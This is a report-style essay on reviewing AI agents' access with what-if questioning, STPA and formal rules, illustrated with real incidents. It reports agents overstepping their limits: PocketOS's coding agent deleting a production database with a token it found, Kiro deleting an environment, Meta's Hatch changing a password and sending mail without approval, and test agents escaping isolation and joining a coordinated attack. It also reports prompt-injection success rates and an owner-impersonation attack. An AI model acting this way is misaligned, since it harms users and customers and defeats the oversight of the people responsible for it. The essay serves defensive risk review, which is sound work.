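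Testing may not reveal such a chain. With a failure rate of 0.001, about 37% of tests with 1,000 runs would show no failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a version of the formula in which each request has its own probability of causing a failure. They find that much of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a small test may not include any of them.

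Repeated attempts in practice are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) report how often attackers succeeded in getting models to follow planted instructions. The last column below applies the formula to the success rate for one attempt:

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if independent |
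|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from a different report, so they are not directly comparable with those for the other two models. In every row, repeated attempts helped the attacker greatly, but less than the formula predicts. A likely reason is that some situations are vulnerable from the start and others resist nearly every attempt.

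Forecasts can also be too low if the test lacks a kind of input that occurs in real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a forecast of the highest risk score that a set of toxic prompts would produce, which was too low for all 11 models tested.

Better estimates are possible but hard to get. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that alters a model's weights to make a rare event more common, then corrects mathematically for the alteration. The method estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, but on small models, and a company that rents access to a model usually can't change its weights. Most teams will have to use rough ranges and check whether their decision would change if an estimate were ten times too low.

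Some links don't need a probability because they are facts someone can check. For example, whether the token can delete the backups is the same in every run, so a team that is unsure should look up the token's scope before calculating anything, instead of entering a probability such as 0.2.

### Are third-order consequences speculation?

A chain of consequences can never be more probable than its earlier steps alone, which gives some support to the objection that third-order consequences are mere speculation. The imagined cascade of 2028 is certainly speculative, since it depends on how cloud firms, utilities and investors would react.

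The links in an access review are often much more certain. A merge triggers the deployment job every time, and the job always holds its token. A chain of four links, each with a probability of 0.99, has a probability of 0.96. How speculative a consequence is depends on the evidence for each link, so two consequences of the same order can differ greatly. On the support agent's log sheet, the deletion of the database and the accounts staff's failure to notice lost income are both third-order. The deletion follows from a scope that anyone can look up, but the failure to notice is a guess about how carefully people read a report.

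A company could use part of the 2028 story in the same way. It can check today whether its own agent would rent servers elsewhere during an outage. It probably can't find out what a power utility's agents would do next. Its chain would end there because the next step has no known mechanism.

### Which chains to treat first

ASEMS Online notes that most what-if reviews give only qualitative results unless the team adds some numbers, for example with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood and severity. For agents, the likelihoods are often the least reliable part. A team can begin with the consequences and use likelihood to choose between chains that would do similar harm. Besides severity, it should consider whether the company can reverse the harm, how long it would take to notice, and how many people it would affect. Four chains from the example might rank as follows, with the most urgent at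 the top:

| What happens | Severity | Reversible? | Time to detect | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code deletes the data and the backups | The business may close | No | Minutes | All customers and staff |
| A help page shows a customer's details | Strangers learn private facts | No | Days or weeks | One customer at a time |
| A discount becomes the general price | The company loses income | Partly, by billing the difference | Up to a month | All customers |
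| A trial merge goes live | Visitors see test pages | Yes | Minutes | That day's visitors |

Reversibility is easy to overestimate. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent or person responsible can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A wrong price would drop from restorable to compensable, at best, once the billing agent had charged someone.

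Restoring an earlier state can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file after a second person had edited it, they erased that person's work in all eight cases. If the company restores yesterday's price file, it may lose a legitimate price change made this morning. Reviewers can also disagree about which of the five classes applies. Sufi, reviewing tools with help from an AI system, agreed with the project's draft ratings in only 75 of 148 cases, so a team should write down the reason for each rating.

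A team should rate the whole chain as well as its worst step. Owiredu-Ashley proposes a seven-level severity scale based on whether an action is reversible, reaches other people or expands anyone's privileges, and reserves the top level for a series of increasingly harmful actions. Three language-model judges mostly agreed with the scale's automatic scoring, but they rated every such series two levels too low because they based their ratings only on an action that reached an outsider. *POLAR* (2026), a system that checks whether an agent's actions can be reversed, calculates a cumulative loss for the whole sequence, so small losses at several steps can count together.

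Ranking chains by likelihood alone can hide a worse outcome. In one of Owiredu-Ashley's tests, a defence reduced successful attacks from 48% to 40%, but runs at the two highest severity levels rose from one to three. Those counts are too small to show that the defence caused the increase, but they are a reason to look at the worst outcomes separately.

How long an error goes undetected often determines how many people it affects. If the billing agent charges 200 customers a day and staff discover the wrong price after three weeks, the company has 4,200 bills to correct. Checking the agent's prices against the approved ones every day would limit that to about 200.

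The ranking should be updated whenever the access changes. Once the company replaces the deployment job's token with one that cannot delete anything, the exposure of customers' details moves to the top of the list.

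## Turning answers into limits on access

A recommendation on the log sheet, such as "the agent cannot change prices", doesn't protect anyone until a program enforces it. Someone has to rewrite it as a rule that a computer can check, and apply the rule at a point the agent cannot avoid. Doshi and colleagues describe a procedure for this. They start with the losses people want to prevent, derive requirements from them, and turn those into formal rules that a separate program would apply to each tool call before it runs.

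### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

The procedure adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method from fields such as aviation. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains that STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which can occur even if every component works as intended. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that can lead to those losses, then draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback comes back. A command can cause a hazard if it is given when it should not be, is missing when it is needed, comes too early or too late, or stops too soon or lasts too long. Finally, the analyst works out what could lead to each unsafe command, such as a sensor that reports the wrong state.

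What-if questioning follows the consequences of a proposed change, while STPA starts from losses and examines the commands that could cause them. An analyst who began with "the company loses its customer data" would find the deployment job's token even if nobody had suggested letting the support agent merge code, because a careless engineer's merge can use the same token. STPA also requires the analyst to consider commands that nobody gives, such as suspending the agent's merges while complaints about a corrected price come in. What-if questioning takes less work when the company is deciding on a single permission. A company could use STPA once for the whole system and what-if questions for each later change.

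ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend STPA and its security version, STPA-Sec, because the risks of agents often come from interactions between components rather than from a flaw in any one of them. However, Barrett and colleagues analyze only one simple arrangement of a controller and a process and leave systems with several agents to later work, so their analysis would not cover the loop between the support agent and the billing agent.

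### From a leaked appointment to formal rules

Doshi and colleagues work through the case of the calendar agent that moved a meeting and told the user's colleagues about a medical appointment. They first list the people the agent affects, who are the user and the other people at the meeting. For each of them, they write down what that person values and turn it into a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss. The others value timely news, so a late notification is a loss. They then ask which behaviour of the agent could cause each loss, and decide which losses are serious enough to prevent. This produces two requirements:

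- Notification emails contain only the essential details of the event, and no private information, such as a personal reason for the change, unless the user authorises it.
- Whenever the agent changes an event, it promptly notifies everyone else who is attending.

The requirements are in tension. An agent that never sends email satisfies the privacy requirement but leaves a colleague waiting in an empty meeting room. A review limited to leaks might well have led to that agent.

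A program cannot check either requirement as it stands, because somebody has to judge what counts as "private" or "promptly". Doshi and colleagues therefore restate them as rules it can check. Every detail of an event is private from anyone not attending it, information derived from other information is at least as private as its source, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. After each call that changes an event, the agent's next step must be to send one email to every attendee.

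Under the privacy rule, the title of the medical appointment cannot reach a colleague, because the colleague is not attending. The program enforcing the rule does not need to understand the title. A language model screening outgoing emails would have to recognise the title as sensitive, and it might fail to do so or block harmless messages.

The privacy rule is an example of information-flow control. The system labels each piece of data, passes the label on to anything computed from it, and refuses to send the data anywhere its label forbids. Programmers have long used this technique to keep unchecked user input out of database queries. It is harder to apply to an agent, because anything the model has read may influence what it writes next. Applied strictly, the rule would treat everything the agent writes after listing the user's appointments as being as private as the most private appointment,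 so the agent could not email anyone. Researchers have tried to relax this restriction by tracking which data actually influenced a result, or by hiding private values from the model.

### Four ways to treat a flow

Doshi and colleagues sort rules into four tiers. The support agent's column is an invented application of the same tiers.

| Tier | Effect | Calendar agent | Support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
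| Blocklist | Always refuses | Private data in an email | Customer records in a merge; any change to the price file |
| Mustlist | Requires a step | One email to each attendee after a change | A message to the web team after each merge |
| Allowlist | Permits without asking | The first notification to each attendee | Edits to the text of existing help pages |
| Confirmation | Asks a person | Private information the user may want to include | Any change to program code |

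The tiers let the developer choose how strict to be, and some choices have side effects. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious developer could forbid the calendar agent to send email once it has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list the events to find the clash, so this rule would also block the emails that the mustlist requires, unless something else sends them. A more flexible option is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. They also suggest asking for confirmation only when an email goes outside the company. That would not have prevented the leak in their own example, where the recipients were the user's colleagues.

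To enforce any of these rules, a program needs information about what each tool can do and how sensitive each piece of data is. The Model Context Protocol has only a few optional annotations, and its guidance to applications is not to trust tools. Doshi and colleagues propose compulsory labels covering at least the tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of the data, and whether the output is verified or untrusted. The program could then block data labelled "private" from going to any tool labelled as able to write externally. If a label for personal information had the value "unsure", the program would ask the user.

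The developer of the support agent's merge tool would probably label it as writing to a repository, which is accurate. But in this company a merge also publishes a web page, so the tool needs the label for external writing as well. It would not need that second label in a company whose repository has no deployment job. The developer cannot know how each company's repository is set up, so whoever maintains the access map has to add the label.

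The labels also have to be accurate. Doshi and colleagues expect accurate labels on tools a company builds itself, but for tools from an open market they suggest relying on trusted vendors or requiring certification. Shi and colleagues found that many tool descriptions do not match the code, which suggests that a company should not accept labels from unknown developers.

### What the Alloy check proves

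Doshi and colleagues modelled the calendar agent's tools in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. They defined each hazard as a condition that is either true or false at a given moment. The condition for a private leak, for instance, is true if private data has reached a tool not authorised to receive it. With the rules in place, the Alloy Analyzer found no sequence of steps, up to a fixed length, that led to such a leak.

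This proves that the rules prevent the leak in the model for all sequences up to that length. The proof is stronger than a test, which may miss a rare failure, because the Analyzer checks every sequence within its limit. The result also does not depend on the agent's good judgment, since the search includes foolish and malicious choices that the rules permit.

The limit on length has the same weakness as a fixed depth in a what-if review. A search limited to three steps would miss the four-step chain from a stranger's ticket to the deleted database.

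Even an unlimited search would cover only the model, so it could not detect that a real tool secretly uploads files, that someone has labelled private data as public, or that the reviewers forgot to list a loss. The Alloy model also treats a flow as acceptable once the user confirms it. If the user clicks "yes" without reading, the leak happens even though the proof is correct. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would intercept real tool calls, and they planned to measure how many risky interactions the approach covers and how it affects users.

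They chose an agent with a single task because precise safety requirements are hard to state for one that can do anything. The support agent's task is already vaguer than the calendar agent's. A program can partly enforce "correct help pages" by restricting the files the agent may change, but nobody can write a formal rule for "small faults" without first deciding which faults are small.

### Reducing the support agent's reach

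The reviewer can see the effect of a limit by deleting an arrow from the access map and repeating the search. The merge permission originally made eight more nodes reachable.

| Change | Newly reachable nodes | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Repository, deployment job, price file, cloud token, billing agent, production database, backups, customer charges |
| The cloud token can no longer delete anything | 6 | All except the database and the backups |
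| A merge no longer triggers deployment | 4 | Repository, price file, billing agent, customer charges |
| A merge no longer triggers deployment, and the billing agent stops reading the price file | 2 | Repository, price file |

None of these changes affects the agent's own permission, which still lets it merge any change to any file. A company that looked only at the agent's settings would have missed all of them.

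To stop reading the price file, the billing agent needs another source of prices, such as a table that only finance staff can edit. Blocking the support agent from changing the file would be easier, but mistakes from other sources, such as an engineer's typing error, would still reach customers' bills.

The map with the fewest nodes is not always the best result. With only two nodes left, nothing the agent merges goes online, so the corrected help pages are never published and the permission no longer serves its purpose. A separate job could publish the help pages, using a token that can write only those pages. This would add nodes to the map, but none would lead to the database, the backups or the bills. The job could still make customer records public, so the company would also need the rule that keeps those records out of merges, or would have to remove the agent's copy of the customer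 database.

### Why an approval does not remove an arrow

The company could also keep the existing deployment job and have an engineer start it after checking each merge. The map would then need a conditional arrow from the repository to the job, labeled "if an engineer approves". Four nodes would be reachable without anyone's help, and the other four only with the engineer's approval. The approval makes the chain less likely, but approved code still runs with the same token as before and can delete the same data.

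A reviewer who deleted the arrow would also stop looking for possible ways around the engineer, such as a nightly job that deploys everything in the repository or an emergency procedure that skips the check.

Approval also becomes less reliable with use. Suppose the agent makes 50 merges a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. The engineer would see a harmful merge about once every 20 working days, after approving roughly a thousand harmless ones, and may have stopped reading them by then. Doshi and colleagues, citing research on "security fatigue," say that people get used to frequent notifications. They propose asking for approval only when a decision could lead to an actual loss, but have not yet measured how much this would help.

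ASD's ACSC and its partners say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They recommend requiring approval for system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs before it is carried out, because an agent that could erase its own log would make any later investigation harder.

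The company can test whether its approvals work. Airport security services project false images of weapons onto their screens to see whether staff notice them. Someone could likewise occasionally add a harmless but forbidden change, such as an altered price in a test file, to the merges awaiting approval. If the engineer approves it, the team should treat the arrow as open until it finds a better check.

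### Which link each safeguard cuts

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) gave the classic statement of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They meant it mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error, but added that it reduces the number of ways in which privileged programs can interact, which means fewer arrows on an access map. They also recommended denying access by default and listing what is permitted. A mistake in that list usually blocks something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through unnoticed. They also argued that protection should be easy to use, or people will not apply it correctly.

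Other common safeguards cut different links, and each one deserves a what-if question of its own:

| Safeguard | Link it cuts | What if |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to change help-page files only | From the agent to the price file and the site's code | a help page can contain code that the deployment job runs? |
| A token that can deploy but not delete | From the token to the database and backups | an engineer widens it to fix an urgent fault? |
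| A token that expires within minutes | From a stolen copy of the token to its later use | the code acts while the token is still valid? |
| Delayed deletion | From a deletion request to permanent loss | the same token can cancel the delay? |
| Separate backups | From the production credential to the last copy of the data | the password for the backups is in the repository? |

People may overestimate the protection an expiring token provides. Expiry stops someone from copying the token and using it a week later, but it doesn't break the chain on the log sheet, because the deployment job receives a valid token each time it runs, and the merged code runs at that moment. Only giving the token a narrower scope would break that link in the chain.

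Delayed deletion, such as Railway's current 48-hour window, does not keep the business running either, unless someone restores the data at once. It helps only if the company notices the deletion before the delay ends. That is likely with a production database, because people notice within minutes that it is gone, but less likely with an archive that staff open once a year.

Separate backups protect against losing data, but they don't protect against wrong data. If the agent enters a discount as the general price, the next backup will contain the same error. The company needs to keep older copies for at least as long as an error may go unnoticed, which could be a month for the billing agent.

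### Official guidance on agent permissions

Government agencies have converged on much the same limits. The UK's NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency tells organisations to decide how much autonomy a system needs, then examine its prompts, tools, networks and reachable services for what could go wrong. It also advises them to close network connections by default where possible and not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards. The NCSC counts API keys, OAuth grants, SSH keys and already logged-in sessions as part of an agent's potential "blast radius". Logged-in sessions are easy to leave off an access map because nobody issued them as credentials for the agent.

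The advice is also to give each agent its own identity. The news site DIGIT adds that this identity should distinguish the agent from human users and individual systems. It also says organisations should use several layers of isolation and check their configuration regularly, since an agent may find and exploit a weakness in it. Formal NCSC guidance will eventually replace the interim advice.

ASD's ACSC's guidance, issued by six agencies, goes further on how agents gain authority. It would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and from delegating to other agents without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and leaves a record. This keeps new routes of access from building up unnoticed. The agencies also want the system to check authorisation at each request, and they use an invented example to show the danger of checking only once. In it, an agent sorts support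 tickets and looks up accounts, and its owner adds another company's scheduling component without reviewing it properly. An attacker takes over the component and, because the agent still relies on permissions it received at start-up, moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten principles for the identity and authorisation of agents on 27 October 2026. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the principles call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, and for keeping what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. NIST considers that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and that stopping a confused deputy requires combining several of the principles. It admits that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

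A company has to use its own map and what-if questions to decide which arrows to cut, because none of this guidance describes its particular systems. "Minimal access" for the support agent might mean merging only help pages, but the company would still have to discover that the deployment job's token can delete backups.

### Repeating the review after a change

On 1 June 1974 an explosion at the Nypro chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. About two months earlier, staff had found a crack in one of six reactors in a row. They removed the reactor and connected its neighbours with a temporary bent pipe so that production could resume. The post of works engineer was vacant at the time. The official inquiry found that nobody had calculated how the pipe would behave under pressure, and that the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The pipe failed and released a cloud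 of cyclohexane, which ignited.

Flixborough became a standard argument for management of change, the practice of reviewing every alteration to a hazardous plant before anyone makes it. In the United States, 29 CFR 1910.119(l) requires this of employers whose processes involve large quantities of dangerous chemicals. They must have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and to facilities that affect the process. Before a change, they must consider:

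- its technical basis
- its effect on safety and health
- how operating procedures have to change
- how long it will last
- who has to authorise it

Employers must also inform and train the affected workers before start-up, and update the plant's safety documents. Under another paragraph of the same rule, employers may use what-if analysis for the plant's main hazard study and must renew that study at least every five years. A plant therefore has both a regular review and one for each change.

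The guidance on agents emphasises regular reassessment, which the NCSC recommends, more than reassessment after particular changes. A closer parallel is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, some of which may also suit companies that deploy them. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the practices include a structured risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment, which should start or resume only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied. This covers the start of an agent's work, but a company can also change an agent's access while it is running.

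Management of change for agents would need at least these triggers:

- Someone adds a tool or changes its code.
- Someone widens a credential anywhere on the access map.
- Someone attaches a new automatic job to something the agent writes.
- Another agent, or a group of employees, begins to rely on the agent's output.
- The provider replaces the underlying language model.

Most of these changes happen outside the agent's settings, and the people who make them, such as an engineer attaching a new job to the website's repository, may not know that the agent exists. The company could therefore run a nightly program that compares the map with the real systems, and put a notice in the repository saying that an agent writes to it.

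The US rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the original design specification. Renewing an expired token with the same scope would qualify, but switching to a new language model would not, because no specification describes a model's behaviour the way a pressure rating describes a pipe. The team does not have to redraw the map when only the model changes, because the agent's reach depends on its tools and credentials. But it does have to recheck every entry in the assumption register that depends on the model's behaviour. A more capable model may also find a route that its predecessor never tried.

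A review after a small change can be short. The team searches the map again, compares the results with the previous ones, and asks what-if questions only about new arrows and changed safeguards.

Temporary changes need the same treatment, as the pipe at Flixborough did. Suppose a deployment fails one evening and an engineer wants to let the job's token delete data again until morning. The support agent's permission to merge, which was acceptable with the narrow token, would again lead to losing the database. The engineer should suspend the agent's merges before widening the token, set the wider token to expire, and restore the merges only after confirming that it has expired.

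## Incidents in which access exceeded what was intended

The support agent and its company are invented, so the what-if questions were bound to find something wrong. Recorded incidents are a harder test of the method. For each one, a reviewer can compare what people intended the agent to access with what it reached, trace the consequences, and look for the false assumption and a question that would have exposed it.

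Once a token has been used to delete a database, it seems obvious to ask what else the token could do. Before the incident, that would have been just one of dozens of questions a team could ask about any of its many tokens. An incident can therefore show that a what-if question could have revealed the problem, but not that a team would have asked it.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment. According to an account that founder Jer Crane posted as lifeof_jer, the agent encountered a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. He wrote that the agent needed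 a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway accepted it for every operation. Deleting the volume, which held the production database, took one request and, by Crane's account, nine seconds.

The agent was meant to do a routine job in staging, but it had permission to read files and run commands on a computer where someone had stored a token. It could therefore do at least whatever the token allowed. Abdelwahab describes the token as valid for the whole account, the broadest access Railway offers. The chain below starts from the permission to read files and run commands. Crane states the assumption about the token himself, and the others are inferred from his account.

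| Order | Consequence | False assumption | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent has a token nobody gave it | The agent will use only the credentials meant for its task | What if it finds a token in another file? |
| 2 | Railway deletes the production volume | The token can only manage domains | What else does Railway accept this token for? |
| 2 | The volume's backups disappear too | The backups do not depend on the volume | What if someone deletes the volume itself? |
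| 3 | PocketOS has no records from the last three months | A recent copy exists elsewhere | How old is the newest backup outside Railway's volumes? |
| 4 | Rental firms do not know who is coming to collect a car | The software will be back before anyone needs it | What do our customers do on a Saturday morning without us? |

PocketOS could have answered two of these questions in advance. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, as Crane points out. A trial deletion of an empty volume would have revealed the token's scope, although Crane writes that nothing warned him about it when he created the token. A reviewer only had to ask what the agent could do with any token stored on that computer, without predicting its strangest step, the decision to delete a volume because of a mismatched credential.

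The harm then spread to the firms' customers. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to pick up vehicles from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and payment histories held by Stripe, a payment company.

Restoring the data caused further problems because the backup PocketOS used was three months old. Businesses that had signed up since then no longer had accounts, but Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected this to take weeks to sort out. A team that lists "restore from backup" as a safeguard should therefore ask what happens if the backup is old.

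### Whether PocketOS got its data back

Published accounts differ on what happened to the data. Crane wrote that three months of reservations were gone. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with a machine-written summary, records "significant data loss". Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says the customer has all its data back.

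The dates explain most of the disagreement. Crane wrote a little over 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway could not yet tell him whether recovery was possible. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes his later post, dated 27 April, which reports that Railway has recovered the data. He had attacked Railway in public and contacted lawyers, so he had little reason to flatter it, and his confirmation is better evidence than Railway's own. Tom's Hardware is slightly more cautious, calling the recovery "apparently" complete. The deletion still disrupted the rental firms, even though the data loss was temporary.

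Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion spread to the records of the customer's backups, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard. He does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery. For PocketOS, the recovery was closer to luck than to a safeguard, because the company could not see or restore those copies and waited more than a day to learn whether they would help.

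Railway already delayed deletions by default, as an earlier post by Abdelwahab explains, but the agent's request took an older route without the 48-hour delay. Railway has since extended the delay to that route and to the backups.

Crane and Railway still disagree about the token. Crane says Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each one is all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one tied to a single project and, optionally, a single environment. If that list is accurate, Crane was wrong about environments. He may still have been right about operations, because the listed tokens are limited by where they work, and only the type designed for outside applications has permissions for particular actions. A token confined to the production project would presumably have been enough to manage its domains, but it might also have been able to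 delete its database, so choosing the narrowest available scope might not have prevented the deletion.

Railway's other remedy is to steer agents towards an MCP server with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. These tools constrain an agent only while it uses them, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent with predefined tools cannot "go rogue" is too strong. The agent at PocketOS sent its request directly, with a token it had found. The same design also keeps tokens off the disk, which more directly addresses what happened at PocketOS.

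### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. The agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents this reply as a written confession, and many headlines described it the same way.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model generates an explanation the way it generates any other answer, from the text in its context. By then that text presumably included the rules, the deletion request and a demand for an explanation, so the model could write a convincing admission whether or not it described what led to the request. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* likewise advises readers to be skeptical of details reported by the chatbot.

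Some of the agent's account can be checked against other records. Crane writes that the rules match those in his project's settings and in Cursor's published instructions, and Railway confirms the request. Nobody can check the guess about staging this way. The agent may have mistaken one environment for the other or never distinguished them, and either would have led to the same request. In both cases, a token without permission to delete volumes would have stopped the deletion.

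Written rules failed to prevent the deletion, whatever led the agent to break them. Crane also cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor agent kept running commands after the user had told it to run nothing, and a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement about PocketOS from Cursor or Anthropic.

### Kiro and the AWS outage

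Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, launched the coding agent Kiro in July 2025. In mid-December, according to four people who spoke to the Financial Times, engineers let Kiro make changes to an AWS system that customers use to examine their costs. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours.

The chain is much shorter than the one at PocketOS. The engineers let the agent work on an issue without intervention. Deleting the environment interrupted the service (first order), and customers in one region could not look up their costs (second order). Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions. They also said that nobody had required a second person's approval, which is normally necessary. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks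 for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

That phrase reflects a false assumption that the engineer's role allowed less than it did. A reviewer could have exposed it by asking, "What if the agent does everything this engineer's account allows?" and then listing the account's permissions.

Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the Financial Times article, blaming the interruption on a misconfigured role. The company said the interruption affected only one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and that it received no enquiries from customers. It also said engineers now need a colleague's review before they get access to production systems.

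The two accounts conflict most sharply over a second, earlier outage, which employees told the Financial Times had involved Amazon Q Developer, an older AI assistant. Amazon first told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its later rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These statements are compatible if the second incident disrupted only something internal. In that case, the dispute is partly about what counts as an AWS outage.

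The two accounts of the December incident overlap more than the rebuttal's tone suggests. Neither side disputes that the role was too broad or that a second person's approval was missing. They disagree about whether Kiro's involvement matters.

### Meta's personal agents

Hatch was Meta's internal name for a personal agent that could book restaurants, shop and manage an inbox. In August 2026, a Meta employee reported that Hatch had gone into Gmail and then changed the password of the employee's account on a health-tracking website, without consent. Kumari's *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers* relays the case from The Information, whose *Inside Meta's Efforts* covered the company's attempts to make Hatch safe before release.

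Hatch was presumably meant to help with email and errands, but its access extended to an account on another company's website. Kumari does not explain how Hatch changed the password. It probably used a reset email, as in the earlier inbox example, since Meta later built a vault to keep reset links and login codes away from the agent. The false assumption was that access to an inbox gives no access to other accounts. Asking "Which accounts send their password resets here?" would have exposed that assumption, and any user can answer the question from memory.

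In other tests, according to Shopifreaks (2026), a newsletter that also summarises The Information's reporting, Hatch sent an email that it had been told to clear with the user first. It moved one tester's travel points into a hotel company's account instead of booking a room. Moxie Marlinspike, creator of the messaging app Signal, got Hatch to reveal a password by emailing the account it could read. A narrower credential would have helped little with the travel points, because an agent with permission to spend points on a hotel can also misspend them.

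An unnamed person familiar with the work told The Information that all of this happened before Meta added a "hard gate", which makes the agent wait for approval before it sends mail, opens a browser or connects to a network. The gate's effect on the error rate is unknown.

In September 2026 Meta launched a personal agent called Muse. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* carries a Reuters investigation based on more than two dozen internal posts. Muse reminded one employee to answer her sister's Signal message, although she had not connected Signal to Muse. A colleague found that Muse had default permission to read notifications on Android phones, where messaging apps show the text of messages.

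Reuters reproduced the result with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* adds that on a Mac, Muse read the messages through accessibility and screenshot permissions the user had granted during set-up, while an iPhone blocked the attempt. Signal's encryption was intact, but it protects messages travelling between phones, and Muse read them after they arrived.

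This incident disproved the assumption that an agent cannot access an app nobody has connected to it. The user had allowed Muse to see notifications (or, according to Google, must have deliberately allowed it), and the first-order consequence was access to content from every app that displays them. The user's sister was also affected, although she had granted no permissions and might not have used Muse at all. To anticipate this, a reviewer would have had to ask what other apps put in the notifications the agent reads.

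Other complaints about Muse are harder to use as evidence. One employee received two bank balances that were not his. Meta blames hallucination, meaning the model made the figures up, which would involve no excess access. Reuters could not determine whether the figures belonged to another user.

An approval step may not cover everything either. RTTNews' *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent Muse In UK* (2026) reports that, according to Meta, users must approve important actions such as purchases. But one employee in the Reuters investigation complained that Muse had booked a non-refundable stay without authorisation. The step may not have applied to that booking, or the employee may have approved it without realising.

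### Consequences that pass through other people

The Information reports an incident with another in-house Meta agent, which a software engineer used to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without approval, which led to sensitive company and user data being exposed to employees who weren't authorised to see it. Meta confirmed the incident but maintained that "no user data was mishandled".

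The engineer wanted an analysis, but the agent could also post to the forum. A colleague probably followed the agent's advice. If so, the agent didn't need access to the data that was exposed, because the colleague had access. The engineer's understanding of the tool left out its effect on people who read the forum, which the question "What if someone does what the agent recommends?" would have brought up.

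For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), 20 AI researchers used and attacked agents over two weeks. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory, access to a chat service and the ability to run commands. The study documents 11 cases. In one, an agent refused to disclose a social security number from an email but then forwarded the whole email with the number in it. In another, someone posing as an agent's owner got the agent to send its contacts a damaging accusation about a third person.

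In the second case, the owner intended the agent to send email on the owner's behalf. The false assumption was that the agent could tell its owner from someone using the owner's name. The contacts received the accusation (first order), and the accused person could have suffered if the contacts believed it (second order). A team could have found the weakness by asking how the agent recognises its owner and what happens if that fails. The study was exploratory and its cases were chosen because they were instructive, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often.

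### Agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that agents had affected real systems during tests. These cases matter for access reviews because a test environment is supposed to give agents no way to affect anything outside it.

Kumari reports that OpenAI found that models in an internal cyber security evaluation in July had got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They reached OpenAI's own research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The assumption that the environment had no usable route out had failed. In an independent investigation published in August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the assumption that agents were isolated from one another had failed too. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them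 joined the attack. A reviewer whose map showed only a single agent would have missed the communication between copies.

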